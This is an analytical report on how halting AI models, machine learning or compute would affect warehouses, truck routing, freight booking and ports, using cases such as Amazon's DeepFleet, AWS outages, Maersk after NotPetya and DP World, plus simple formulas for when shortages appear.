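DeepFleet is a set of four models that predict what robots will do next. The researchers trained them on records from Amazon's warehouses, which show where each robot was, which way it faced, where it was going and whether it was carrying anything. They set aside seven days of data from seven warehouse floors for testing, then compared each model's predictions of 60 seconds of movement with what the robots did.

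| Model | How it represents the floor | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history, plus all other robots and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | A picture in which each location is a pixel | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
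| Graph-floor | A network of locations joined by permitted moves | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after allowing for differences in timing. The congestion error is the relative error in predicting the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in one another's way. If a trip takes 50 seconds but would take 40 on an empty floor, the robot loses 20% of its travel time. An error of 3.4% would mean predicting about 19.3% or 20.7%.

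The robot-centric model did best overall. The researchers think a model can infer the state of the whole floor from local interactions, so giving every robot a view of everything wastes parameters. The image-floor model predicted that robots would make large jumps from one second to the next. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training data.

These tests measured prediction, not how many parcels a warehouse shipped. *DEEPFLEET* describes practical uses, such as rerouting robots around expected jams, as still in development. Other software already controls the traffic that DeepFleet predicts. Amazon knows exactly which algorithms its robots run and could in principle simulate them, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that the company wanted a learned model because simulating a couple of thousand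 robots faster than real time takes too much computing.

The evidence for the 10% figure is less clear. Neither publication describes an experiment behind it. The article says near its start that DeepFleet can already help to assign tasks and route robots, making them 10% more efficient, but it says at the end that the models will initially predict congestion and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal.

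Even if the figure is right, the loss from switching DeepFleet off would be modest. A trip that takes 90 seconds with it would take 100 without it. If the workstations are always waiting for robots, the warehouse would ship 10% less. If the people at the workstations are the slowest part, shipments would fall by less. A manager could also put more robots on the floor to reduce the loss.

A machine-learning halt would stop DeepFleet. It handles only robot traffic, so a model withdrawal should not affect it, but a loosely worded withdrawal order might cover it, as it might cover pretrained forecasting models.

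Machines that depend on learned vision would lose more than the older floor robots, which navigate by markers on the ground. A robotic arm that picks loose groceries usually needs a learned model to recognise each item and decide how to grip it, and no classical method does this well for thousands of different products. Amazon's Proteus robot, which drives among employees, probably relies on learned vision too. People can take over from the arms if there is room to stand and somebody is on shift.

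### Where people cannot reach the goods

The British online grocer Ocado stacks its bins directly on top of one another under a grid of rails. Robots drive across the top and lift the bins out. If the bin they need is equally likely to be anywhere in a stack of 20, they have to move an average of 9.5 others first. Goods in crane stores are also hard to reach, because the racks can be as tall as a ten-storey building and the aisles are just wide enough for a crane.

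The warehouse management system records what is in each bin, and the controller decides which robot or crane moves it. If either fails, the warehouse can't fill orders automatically. Technicians could retrieve a few bins of urgent medicine by hand, but not the thousands that a day's grocery orders require. A learned model may predict which bins staff will need the next day so that robots can move them near the top overnight. Without the model, the robots have to dig more to reach those bins, and the warehouse slows down.

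Ocado has twice lost the use of such a site because of a fire. In February 2019 a fault in a battery charger started a fire that destroyed its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, which had handled about 30,000 orders a week, roughly a tenth of the company's capacity. In July 2021 three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, in London, and started a fire that damaged only a small part of the grid. Ocado still had to close the whole site for several days and cancel orders.

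Each fire closed only one site, but in a compute halt every grid that depends on a data centre could stop on the same day. The halt would leave the buildings and the food intact, so it would resemble the Erith fire more than the Andover one, at least until the chilled food went off.

### How much of the work robots did by 2026

Walmart is the largest grocer in the United States, so its figures are the most relevant to food. In February 2026 its finance chief, John David Rainey, said that about 60% of its American stores were receiving some freight from automated distribution centres, according to CIO Dive. He also said that machines handled about 50% of the volume in its e-commerce fulfilment centres. A store counts towards the 60% even if only a few of its pallets come from an automated centre, so the figure is not the share of freight that was automated.

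Both figures were likely to rise. Vuocolo reported in *Walmart's investment in automation is set to peak in the coming year* that a couple of thousand facilities were due to get some automation during 2026. A couple of regional distribution centres had just retired conveyor belts that had run for 20 to 30 years. Those belts were also a form of automation, in use long before warehouses adopted machine learning. At a centre in Opelousas, Louisiana, Walmart spent more than $330 million on modernisation and moved the existing workers into jobs focused on the robots. Those workers would still be there in a halt, but the modernised centre might give them few ways to work by hand.

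Amazon had a million robots at more than 300 sites by mid-2025, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that robots assisted with roughly 75% of its orders. A robot can assist with an order just by carrying the shelf to a person. This figure is different from the 75% of its operations that Amazon hopes to automate, according to internal documents that Vuocolo mentions.

Medicine wholesalers have long used machines called A-frames, which drop packs of pills from vertical channels onto a moving belt. Staff usually refill the channels by hand, so they can also take packs out that way. Central pharmacies that fill prescriptions with robots are harder to replace. Company figures cannot be added up to give a national share of automated supply, because each company counts something different.

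### When Amazon's warehouses lost the cloud

Amazon runs much of its warehouse software on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its own cloud-computing business. On 7 December 2021 a surge of traffic overwhelmed part of the AWS network in Virginia. The main fault lasted about seven hours, according to AWS (2021), and some services took several hours longer to recover.

Scanners stopped working inside the warehouses. Lawler (2021), in *Amazon outage isn’t just online*, reported that robotic shelves stood still, whole sites shut down and some workers checked truck loads with pen and paper. A worker's photo in Vice showed a scanner rejecting a login, and the worker said managers were trying to work out a manual method. That site evidently had no manual fallback ready, meaning a way for people to do the task when the usual system is off. Data Center Dynamics reported that other staff went to lunch early,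 then swept floors or took unpaid leave when the scanners still did not work. Amazon would not disclose how many warehouses the outage affected.

Drivers who already had a route did better than those without one, who could not start. Soper (2021), in *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc*, reported that some contractors told drivers with routes to switch their phones to airplane mode and stay logged in, so that the saved route stayed usable. A contractor told Business Insider that most vans on the West Coast were still empty when the software failed, and that nobody could tell which parcels belonged in which van (*Amazon's web-server outage caused some warehouses and deliveries to come to a screeching halt*, 2021). One contractor in Florida told Vice that about half of its drivers could deliver. Another, on the West Coast, cancelled the whole day's deliveries. The lost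 day was hard to make up just before Christmas because the vans had no spare room for the leftover parcels.

The second outage, which was longer, began on the night of 19 October 2025, when a software bug erased the network address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, so other programs could not connect to it. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but the backlog caused further faults. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the whole event at about fourteen and a half hours. A warehouse worker quoted by GeekWire spent 10 hours waiting for the system to come back. Customers reported that parcels would arrive a day late, and one said Amazon had cancelled a grocery order. These are individual accounts, and Amazon published no count of late deliveries.

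In both outages, servers already running in Virginia kept running. The failures were in the services that let programs connect to one another, start new servers or check who was logging in. A compute halt would switch off the servers as well, so these outages understate its effect on a warehouse that depends on the cloud. They are very weak evidence about the effects of a machine-learning halt, because the ordinary software failed too. Each outage ended within a day, so Amazon had little reason to improvise.

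### When Morrisons could not see its stock

On 21 November 2024 a ransomware attack hit Blue Yonder, an American company that runs logistics software for other firms. Its customers included Morrisons, a British supermarket chain with about 500 stores. According to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024), Morrisons said it had lost the warehouse management systems for fresh food and produce, but those for frozen food and room-temperature goods still worked.

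Morrisons switched to backup systems but could not see its stock levels for several days, according to Tech Monitor, which cited its chief executive, Rami Baitieh. Suppliers said they could not complete deliveries because of the outage, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Morrisons warned the smaller shops it supplies that availability could fall to 60% on some lines, according to The Stack, which cited the trade magazine The Grocer. That figure was for the worst-affected products. Average availability was presumably higher, and customers could still buy tins and frozen food as usual.

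Morrisons was back to normal in December, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Baitieh also blamed the attack for slower sales growth over Christmas. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reported that Sainsbury's, a larger rival, had its service back by 26 November. The two chains used the same supplier but recovered at very different speeds, so the effect of a halt would probably vary widely between companies that look alike from outside.

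The attack affected staff scheduling at around 11,000 Starbucks stores in North America. Managers wrote schedules on paper and calculated pay by hand. *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, 2025) uses Morrisons and Starbucks to argue that one attack can bring global operations to a standstill. That overstates what happened at both companies, because Morrisons kept supplying its stores and the reported trouble at Starbucks was with schedules and pay.

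More usefully, they recommend keeping a second copy of the warehouse management system, and suggest one inside the warehouse that can work offline. A copy on a machine in the building would work during a cyberattack or a compute halt, whereas a copy in another data centre would protect a company from most cyberattacks but not from a halt. They also mention a late 2023 attack on the retailer Ace Hardware that shut down its warehouse management system and stopped shipments nationwide.

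### How much throughput would survive

The table estimates throughput, the quantity a warehouse ships in a day, as a percentage of normal during the first week of a halt. The estimates are judgements based on the cases above and simple assumptions. The compute halt has two columns because some warehouses run their software on machines in the building and others in the cloud.

| Warehouse | Model withdrawal | Machine-learning halt | Compute halt, software in the building | Compute halt, software in the cloud |
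|---|---|---|---|---|
| People walk, products have fixed places | 98–100% | 95–100% | 60–90% | 40–67% |
| People walk, products go anywhere | 98–100% | 95–100% | 60–90% | 25–50% with a printed stock list, near zero without |
| Robots bring shelves to people | 98–100% | 85–100% | 60–90% | 0–10% |
| Dense grid or crane store | 98–100% | 75–100% | 60–90% | Near zero |

A model withdrawal would barely affect these warehouses, since general-purpose models do not find or move the goods. In a machine-learning halt, a warehouse where robots bring the shelves could lose up to 10% from slower traffic and a little more from machines that need learned vision. The bottom of the range for grids applies to sites with many robotic arms. If arms pick 30% of the items and staff can take over only half of that work, the site loses 15%, and extra digging for bins could add several percentage points to the loss.

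In a compute halt, a warehouse with its own machines could keep moving goods, but shops' orders would no longer arrive automatically. The warehouse could repeat last week's deliveries for a few days while staff collected corrections by phone. Warehouses that serve online shoppers would run out of work because the websites would be down.

The figures for working without any software are based on how long each pick might take. If finding an item and writing it down takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as usual, the same staff ship between 67% and 40% of the normal amount. Where products are stored wherever there is space and the printed list of locations gradually goes out of date, 2 to 4 times as long seems more realistic. Morrisons warned that availability on some lines could fall to 60%, which is near the top of these ranges, but it had a backup system. Extra shifts would raise the figures, and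 a shortage of people who know the building would lower them.

The effect on shops depends on the mix of warehouses that supply them. Suppose a retailer sends half its store freight from robotic grids and half from warehouses where people walk to fixed places, and all of them run their software in the cloud. In a compute halt, the grids would ship almost nothing and the other warehouses 40% to 67% of their normal volume, so the stores would receive 20% to 33% of their normal deliveries. In a machine-learning halt, the retailer would still ship at least 85%.

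## Truck routing, freight booking and ports

Most software that assigns goods to trucks and plans the order of their stops uses classical optimisation, so it would keep running through a model withdrawal or a machine-learning halt. Booking trucks from other companies is more exposed, because by 2026 some large freight brokers had handed much of that work to language-model agents. In a model withdrawal, people would have to do that work by phone again.

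### The vehicle routing problem

The earlier example of classical optimisation, choosing routes for a depot's trucks, is called the vehicle routing problem. The solver assigns every stop to a truck and puts each truck's stops in order. It searches for the routes with the shortest total distance that overload no truck and keep to customers' delivery hours, called time windows.

Two identical trucks that can each supply three shops can divide six shops between them in ten ways. Each truck then has three possible round trips from the depot, ignoring direction. That makes 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 plans, which a person could check by hand. With 12 shops and six to a truck, there are about 60 million plans. With 24 shops and 12 to a truck, a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about 2.5 million years to check them all. Exact solvers avoid most of this work by proving that whole groups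 of plans cannot beat the best one found so far, but they may not finish before the trucks have to leave.

Finding a good plan is much easier. Suppose three of the six shops lie north of the depot and three lie south, and one truck can visit the three on either side by driving 16 km. A careless plan that sends both trucks in both directions might take 52 km, with one truck driving 24 km and the other 28 km. If the trucks swap one shop each so that each serves only one side, the total falls to 32 km. A program can try thousands of such swaps a second, keep those that shorten the total and stop when no swap shortens it further. The result may not be the shortest plan possible, but it is usually close.

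Delivery time windows make it harder to find a good route. If one northern shop takes deliveries only before 7am and its neighbour only after noon, a truck may have to go north twice.

### What machine learning adds to routing

A solver needs an estimate of how long each drive and each stop will take. The simple method uses the average speed on each road at each hour. A learned model can also account for weather, roadworks and current traffic, and can predict that unloading at a particular hospital will take forty minutes because the dock is usually full.

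In a machine-learning halt, planners would go back to averages, which a company could save in a table beforehand. The averages would be wrong mostly on unusual days, and the standard protection is to leave more slack in the schedule. Three extra minutes at each of ten stops add up to half an hour, or 5% of a ten-hour shift.

Models can also learn why experienced drivers depart from the shortest route, such as when parking is impossible on one street at noon. In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran a contest in which teams used thousands of past delivery routes to predict the order in which good drivers would make their stops. William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won with a classical search. They looked for patterns in the drivers' routes, such as finishing one delivery zone before starting the next, and wrote them into the search as rules. Rules like these would remain usable during a machine-learning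 halt.

### How UPS plans its routes

The parcel company UPS built ORION, one of the largest routing systems in the world, on classical optimisation. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by UPS employees, describes how ORION chooses the order of stops for 55,000 American drivers, who each make about 140 to 160 stops a day.

UPS tested an exact model and found it too slow. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and one wasted minute per driver per day costs the company $15 million a year. ORION therefore starts with a reasonable route and improves it. It cuts a few links and reconnects the stops in a different order, or takes out a group of stops and reinserts them elsewhere. It sometimes accepts a worse route for a while so the search does not get stuck. During the four hours or so of morning loading, ORION calculates a new route for every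 van once a minute.

The first version of ORION failed its road tests. Its planned routes were short, but they changed from day to day, didn't fit how staff had loaded the van and put some business deliveries near the end of the afternoon. The maps were also wrong in places. UPS solved much of this by bringing back its base routes, which its engineers had planned on paper since the 1970s and which follow a fixed path through every street in an area. ORION now adds up penalties for travel, waiting, lateness and moving customers from their usual place in the base route, and searches for the order of stops with the lowest total.

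UPS expected ORION to save 100 million miles, 10 million gallons of fuel and $300 million to $400 million a year once it was fully deployed. An internal group that reports to the chief financial officer checked the estimates, but nobody outside the company did. With 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, 100 million miles comes to 7.3 miles per driver per day, within the 6 to 8 miles given in FreightWaves' *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t defy the law of physics*.

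The savings from ORION give a rough upper limit on the time UPS drivers would lose without it. At $15 million for each minute per driver per day, savings of $300 million to $400 million equal 20 to 27 minutes. The true figure is lower because part of the saving is fuel. UPS plans eight to nine hours of work for each van, so going back to base routes would lengthen the day by at most 4% to 6%. A driver who could not work late would miss five to nine stops.

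Even that may be too high, because drivers know things that aren't in the software. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis, who led the project, says that software and a driver together do better than either alone. UPS can also fall back on its base routes, which planners have to keep up to date for ORION to use.

A compute halt would be worse because it could switch off both of the data centres that run ORION, which back each other up. UPS would also lose the software that prints a label on each parcel showing its van and shelf. Before UPS introduced those labels, loaders memorised up to three base routes each. Today's loaders have had no reason to learn them, so the depot would need printed copies, and loading would be slow for the first few days. The vans could still go out, whereas Amazon drivers with no saved route could not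 during the 2021 cloud outage.

Parcel vans gain more from routing software than most trucks that carry essentials. A truck taking a full load to one supermarket has no stops to reorder, and a truck visiting three shops has only a few possible routes. For such fleets, most of the saving comes from deciding which truck serves which shops. A company can keep last month's assignments and adjust them by hand.

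### When longer routes become lost deliveries

Extra driving time reduces deliveries only when a fleet runs out of drivers or trucks. Let *u* be the fraction of available driver hours that the company normally uses, and let *x* be the fractional increase in the time needed for each delivery. The same deliveries then need *u*(1 + *x*) of the available hours. If that is 1 or less, everything still arrives. If it is more than 1, the retained share, meaning the fraction of normal deliveries that still arrives, is

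1 ÷ [*u*(1 + *x*)]

| Extra time per delivery | 90% of driver hours normally in use | 95% in use | 100% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| 20% | 93% | 88% | 83% |

A fleet with a tenth of its hours to spare could still deliver everything without its routing software, but it would pay more for fuel and overtime. For UPS, the extra fuel would be about 0.7 gallons per driver per day.

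The weeks before Christmas are the worst time to lose the software. UPS often handles twice its normal volume then. On its busiest day of 2015 it delivered 34 million parcels, compared with about 16 million on a typical day. Companies that carry mixed loads could postpone clothes and toys to make room for food and medicine, so even with a full fleet they might not have to cut essential deliveries by as much as the table suggests.

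### Booking freight

A manufacturer that needs to hire a truck often asks a broker to find one among thousands of haulage firms. The manufacturer emails the details of the load, and the broker replies with a price. If the manufacturer accepts, the broker enters the order, finds a haulier and books a time at each warehouse. Someone then has to track the truck and tell the manufacturer if it is late. Each step is simple, but the work was hard to automate with older software because people word their emails differently.

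Language models can read the emails. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American freight brokers, began using agents built on these models in 2023, according to Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*. By March 2026 it had hundreds of agents. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported average times of 32 seconds for a quote and 90 seconds for processing an order, and said it had automated appointments at 42,000 locations.

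The company also compared truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. Those with orders and appointments handled by AI agents reached the market 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7% better. A load that takes four days with the agents might take about half a day longer without them. But this was not an experiment, and if the agents got the easier shipments, the real difference is smaller.

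The staff hours saved are more useful for judging the effect of a halt. In McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said that the order agent alone saved 600 hours a day. The company said in January 2026 that another group of agents, which checks on missed pickups of small loads that share a truck, saved more than 350 hours a day. Together that is about 950 hours a day, or the work of about 120 people on eight-hour shifts.

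These 120 people would be less than 1% of the workforce, but the two figures leave out quotes, appointments and tracking. The company's overall productivity gives an upper limit on the loss. Trucking Dive reported that productivity had risen 40% since the end of 2022, while average headcount had fallen from just over 14,500 to just under 13,000 in a year. If the agents were responsible for the whole gain and it disappeared overnight, the remaining staff could do 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of their current work in normal hours. With ten-hour days instead of eight, they could do 89%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because better management and older software must account for some of the gain.

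Withdrawing the models would slow booking but not stop it. Customers would wait hours for a quote that now takes seconds, and brokers' staff would call warehouses to arrange appointments, as many of them did a few years ago. They would struggle most in the first days, especially if contact details and notes on half-finished bookings were stored in the agents' software. Some calls might also go unanswered because the warehouse had been using an AI agent to answer its phone.

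Large supermarket chains are partly protected because they usually move goods from their distribution centres in their own trucks or under long contracts, so they don't need a quote for each trip. Brokers matter more for loads going to the distribution centres, particularly when a supplier needs an extra truck at short notice, as many probably would in a shortage.

Other companies have followed C.H. Robinson in building AI agents. S&P Global (2025) named project44 and FourKites, which track shipments, and WiseTech, whose software many international freight companies use. The shipping company Maersk has also launched an AI tool for customs. In October 2026, C.H. Robinson extended its own agents to international freight. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reported that they cut the time for a quote from days to minutes and mentioned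 medical supplies among the uses.

Mergers could concentrate the effects of a withdrawal further. That same month, Fisher (2026), in *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*, reported a deal to combine two of the largest brokers that own few trucks. If RXO's work moves onto C.H. Robinson's agents, a withdrawal would leave more customers waiting for the same staff to answer the phone.

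### Driverless trucks

An AI halt that stopped driverless trucks would not cause shortages, because the trucks carry too little freight. The American company Aurora began running heavy trucks without a driver on public roads in 2025. Aurora (2026) said that its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, on ten routes across the southern United States. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so four or five drivers would cover that distance in a year.

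Aurora expected its fleet to grow to a couple of hundred trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), and its manufacturing partner was aiming to build 1,000 a year. Its rival Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service by September but planned to before the end of the year, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported. Kodiak's existing business is hauling sand off-highway for oil and gas wells.

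Trucks move over 30 million tons of goods a day in the United States (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). If 200 driverless trucks each moved 20 tons a day, they would carry 4,000 tons, or about one ton in every 7,500.

These trucks use learned models to recognise what is on the road, so a machine-learning halt would stop them. This would endanger other road users more than supplies. A truck stopped on a highway can block several lanes, and Paxton points out that it has nobody on board to set out warning flares. A halt order would need to let trucks finish their journeys or at least park somewhere safe. Human drivers could then take over any truck that still has a steering wheel, if the company could find drivers.

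Ports are easier to automate than roads because vehicles there follow known routes in a closed area. Paxton gives the example of Westwell, a Shanghai company that builds autonomous trucks for ports. A port that has replaced its drivers with such trucks would lose more in a machine-learning halt than the road network would.

### Maersk after NotPetya

The best evidence on running global freight by hand comes from Maersk, which was the world's largest container shipping company in 2017. NotPetya, a computer virus probably meant to damage computers in Ukraine, reached Maersk on 27 June that year. It infected more than 60,000 of the company's PCs, according to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*.

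Maersk's ships could still sail and most of the cranes were in working order, but terminals had lost the files showing what was in each container and where it should go next. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the gates were closed at 17 of Maersk's 76 terminals and that trucks queued outside with nowhere to take their loads. The booking website was also down, so staff took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp, tracked them in spreadsheets and taped paper documents to containers. The Belgian magazine Computable described the result as great administrative chaos.

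Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, gave the best-known figures at Davos the following January. He said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. According to Ti Insight, he said volume had fallen by only 20% and people had handled the other 80% manually. If the drop lasted all ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two normal days of traffic. The attack cost the company about $300 million.

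These figures may not be reliable, because Snabe gave them while publicly praising his staff and did not explain how he measured volume. An average of 80% could also include terminals that worked almost normally and others that were shut. The ten-day figure is doubtful too, because Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, says that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Both could be true if Maersk restored the essential systems first.

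The 80% figure is probably too high for a compute halt. Maersk's competitors, customers and customs authorities still had most of their computers, and its staff could use WhatsApp because other companies' data centres were running. In a halt, staff might have had only the telephone, and every other shipping company would have been making the same calls. With a day's notice, though, Maersk could have printed the cargo lists for every ship due that week, which would have replaced the most important files it lost.

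Like the attack on JBS, NotPetya took away ordinary records, so it is not much help in judging narrower halts.

### The DP World stoppage in Australia

DP World Australia came closer to the conditions of a halt in November 2023, because it cut its own internet connection. The company handled about 40% of the country's container trade, through terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle. On 10 November it found an intruder in its network and disconnected to contain the damage, though nobody had encrypted or wiped its machines.

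Cranes could still lift containers off ships, but trucks could not collect them, because the systems that book trucks in and match each one to a container needed the internet connection. The terminals reopened on 13 November with about 30,000 containers waiting. DP World cleared the backlog by 20 November, about seven days after the three-day stoppage ended.

The time needed to clear a backlog depends on spare capacity:

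days to clear = containers waiting ÷ extra containers the port can handle per day

DP World had to move about 4,300 containers a day on top of normal traffic. If 30,000 containers was three days' normal business, its terminals ran more than 40% above their usual rate that week. A port with 10% spare capacity would need 30 days to recover from the same stoppage. If truck drivers were also short of hours, recovery would take longer.

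Other Australian terminals worked normally throughout, but in a compute halt they would not. Most containers hold goods that can wait, though, and a port can release urgent medicine first if it knows which container holds it. A printed cargo list at the gate would therefore be useful, even if the port expected to be offline for only a weekend.

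## How to estimate the time until shortages appear

How soon shelves would empty during a halt depends on how much stock the shops have, how fast people buy it, and the capacity of warehouses and trucks. A short formula combines all three. It is crude, but it shows which matters most.

### From deliveries to days

Suppose a shop normally sells *D* units of a product a day and has *C* days of cover, so its stock is *C* × *D*. During a disruption, customers try to buy *m* × *D* units a day. Here *m* is the demand multiplier, which is demand during the disruption divided by normal demand. Deliveries bring in *r* × *D* units a day, where *r* is the retained share. The stock falls by (*m* − *r*) × *D* units a day, so it lasts

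*T* = *C* ÷ (*m* − *r*) days

If *m* is no bigger than *r*, deliveries keep up with demand and the product never runs out. The table shows how many days a product with three days of cover lasts.

| Retained share of deliveries | Normal demand | Demand up 20% | Demand up 50% | Demand up 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | 15 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 60 | 12 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 15 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 3 |
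| 50% | 6 | 4.3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 0% | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |

With no deliveries and normal demand, the stock lasts three days. If 80% of deliveries arrive, it lasts 15 days. If customers also buy 50% more than usual, it lasts only 4.3 days.

Only the difference between *m* and *r* matters, so losing a tenth of deliveries has the same effect as a 10% rise in demand. In the narrower halts, however, large rises in demand are more likely than large losses of deliveries. Losing a forecasting model or a routing program might reduce deliveries by a few percent, whereas worried shoppers can raise sales of some goods by half. A shop that gets every delivery but faces a 50% rise in demand runs out in six days, while a shop that loses a fifth of its deliveries and has normal demand lasts 15.

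After a shop runs out of stock, it can still sell what arrives each day, unless deliveries have stopped completely. Each delivery meets *r* ÷ *m* of that day's demand. If deliveries are at 80% of normal, the shop can meet 80% of demand when customers are calm, but only 53% when demand rises by half. The shelf is stocked soon after the truck arrives and empty by evening.

In practice *m* and *r* change from day to day, so the product runs out when the running total of each day's *m* − *r* reaches *C*.

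### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide the shops and products that run out first. If four shops out of five get all their deliveries and the fifth gets none, 80% of deliveries arrive and the formula gives 15 days, but the fifth shop is empty after three. Similarly, a shop with three days of cover on average might have one day of bread and several weeks of salt.

*C* should include only stock that can reach customers. British manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers turned over their stock 10.5 times in 2001, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, so the supply chain held about 35 days of stock. Little of that was in shops. Breweries held about two weeks' worth of beer, but supermarkets had only two days' worth of their best sellers. *C* should also exclude stock that a distribution centre cannot find or release.

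People can keep eating food they have at home after the shops run out. Poorer households and elderly people tend to have less of it because they shop more often for smaller amounts, so empty shelves affect them sooner. Food that spoils quickly runs short earlier, since a shop cannot build up three weeks of lettuce before a halt.

Substitution can make one shortage less serious but hasten another. A family that cannot find bread can eat rice, which raises *m* for rice. Similarly, if city pubs ran out of beer and their customers went to supermarkets, the supermarkets would run out sooner.

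### Time-to-survive and time-to-recover

Goods pass through several sites on their way to a shop, and the time until a shortage depends on which site fails. In the earlier milk example, the shop had two days of stock and the distribution centre had three, so milk lasts five days if the dairy stops but two if the distribution centre stops. If the dairy stops but another can supply half the usual amount, the milk lasts 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or ten days.

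Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, did this calculation for Ford. They define time-to-survive as the longest the whole system can run without loss after a particular site fails, and time-to-recover as how long that site needs to return to full function. A site is a danger if its time-to-recover is longer than its time-to-survive.

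Their model treats the supply chain as a network, removes a site and uses classical optimisation to find the company's best response, which can include moving stock, switching to other suppliers or idling some plants. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could have failed without reducing Ford's sales, while 408 would have caused very high losses. Many suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. Some of the largest risks came from cheap parts that Ford had not considered strategic.

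In an AI halt, the relevant time-to-recover is the time people need to get a manual fallback working, which may be much shorter than the halt. Suppose staff at the distribution centre take four days to start shipping from paper lists. The shop then has no milk for two days, even if the halt lasts a year.

Companies may not be good judges of their own recovery time. Simchi-Levi explains in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* that suppliers tend to give optimistic recovery times because they know a manufacturer will not accept a long one. Governments that ask logistics firms how quickly they could switch to paper should expect similarly optimistic answers. The Ford model can also handle several sites failing together, as they would in a halt.

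### How panic buying empties shelves

Most panic buyers do not buy very much. In March 2020, as Britain approached its first pandemic lockdown, only 3% of dry pasta buyers and 6% of liquid soap buyers took home extraordinary quantities, according to figures from the market research firm Kantar reported by Which? (2020).

O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, used Kantar's records of 17,093 British households that scanned everything they brought home. Spending on staples such as tins, rice and pasta peaked on 14 March 2020 at more than 80% above the same day in 2019. Over the four weeks before lockdown, households bought 49% more dried pasta than a year earlier and more than twice as much soap.

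For the 30 types of product whose sales rose most, 70% of the increase came from households buying the product more often, and the rest from larger purchases each time. People made only slightly more shopping trips than usual, but they were more likely to buy pasta on each trip. Suppose 100 customers normally buy one packet each per day. If 140 buy pasta and ten of them take a second packet, sales rise by half, even though no one bought more than two packets.

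A 49% rise in pasta sales for 28 days adds up to almost 14 extra days of normal sales. That extra pasta had moved from shops and warehouses into kitchen cupboards. Even with normal deliveries, a shop with three days of stock would have run out in about six days.

The first gaps on the shelves can then cause further buying. A customer who sees one, in the shop or in a news photograph, has a good reason to buy now, even if they know there is enough pasta in the country, because other people are likely to do the same. Each purchase makes the next gap more likely, and shoppers who were not worried at first have to join in or risk going without. A shop may limit how much each person can buy, which leaves more for others but can also look like confirmation that supplies are short.

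Purchase limits reduce demand only modestly because few customers buy large amounts. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs throughout the four weeks would have cut the average rise in purchases of the 30 types of product from 44% to 34%, assuming that nobody found a way around it. With normal deliveries, stock equal to three days of normal sales would have lasted 8.8 days instead of 6.8. The supermarkets introduced their limits in the last few days before lockdown, when demand was already returning to normal. A limit also doesn't help people who can't afford to stock up. Households in the highest social group bought 54% more of these products than a year earlier, compared with 33% more in the lowest.

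These figures do not directly forecast demand during an AI halt. In March 2020 people expected to spend weeks at home, so they had a reason to buy extra food even if they expected shops to stay stocked. But the data record purchases, which understate demand for products that had sold out. If an AI halt made people doubt deliveries, demand for some storable foods could plausibly rise by 50%, though the rise might last only a week or two.

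### Predictions for a complete truck stoppage

The best-known estimates of how soon a country would run short of supplies assume that every truck stops at once, which is much worse than most AI halts. Alan McKinnon, then a professor of logistics at Heriot-Watt University, carried out the main British study in 2004. Commercial Motor commissioned it for a publicity campaign called National Truck Week, so it wanted to show how much the country needs trucks.

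In *Life without Trucks*, McKinnon assumed that all trucks of 3.5 tonnes or more would stop at midnight without warning. Vans, cars and buses would keep running, though vans carry only about 5% as much freight as trucks. He also assumed that nobody would panic buy, because its effect was too hard to estimate. He concluded that after five days, shops would have run out of most groceries and half of all cars would have no fuel.

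The study bases its estimates mostly on days of cover, meaning how long stocks would last without new deliveries. Shops get fresh and chilled food about one and a half times a day, and distribution centres send it straight on without storing it, so it would run out almost at once. A typical filling station sold 80,000 to 100,000 litres a week and had tanks for about 50,000 to 55,000, which operators did not usually fill, so it would run dry in three to four days. Hospitals would suspend non-urgent surgery within a day, because they keep little clean laundry and rely on outside firms to wash their bedding and uniforms. They held about a week's supply of consumables and more than a week's supply of medicines.

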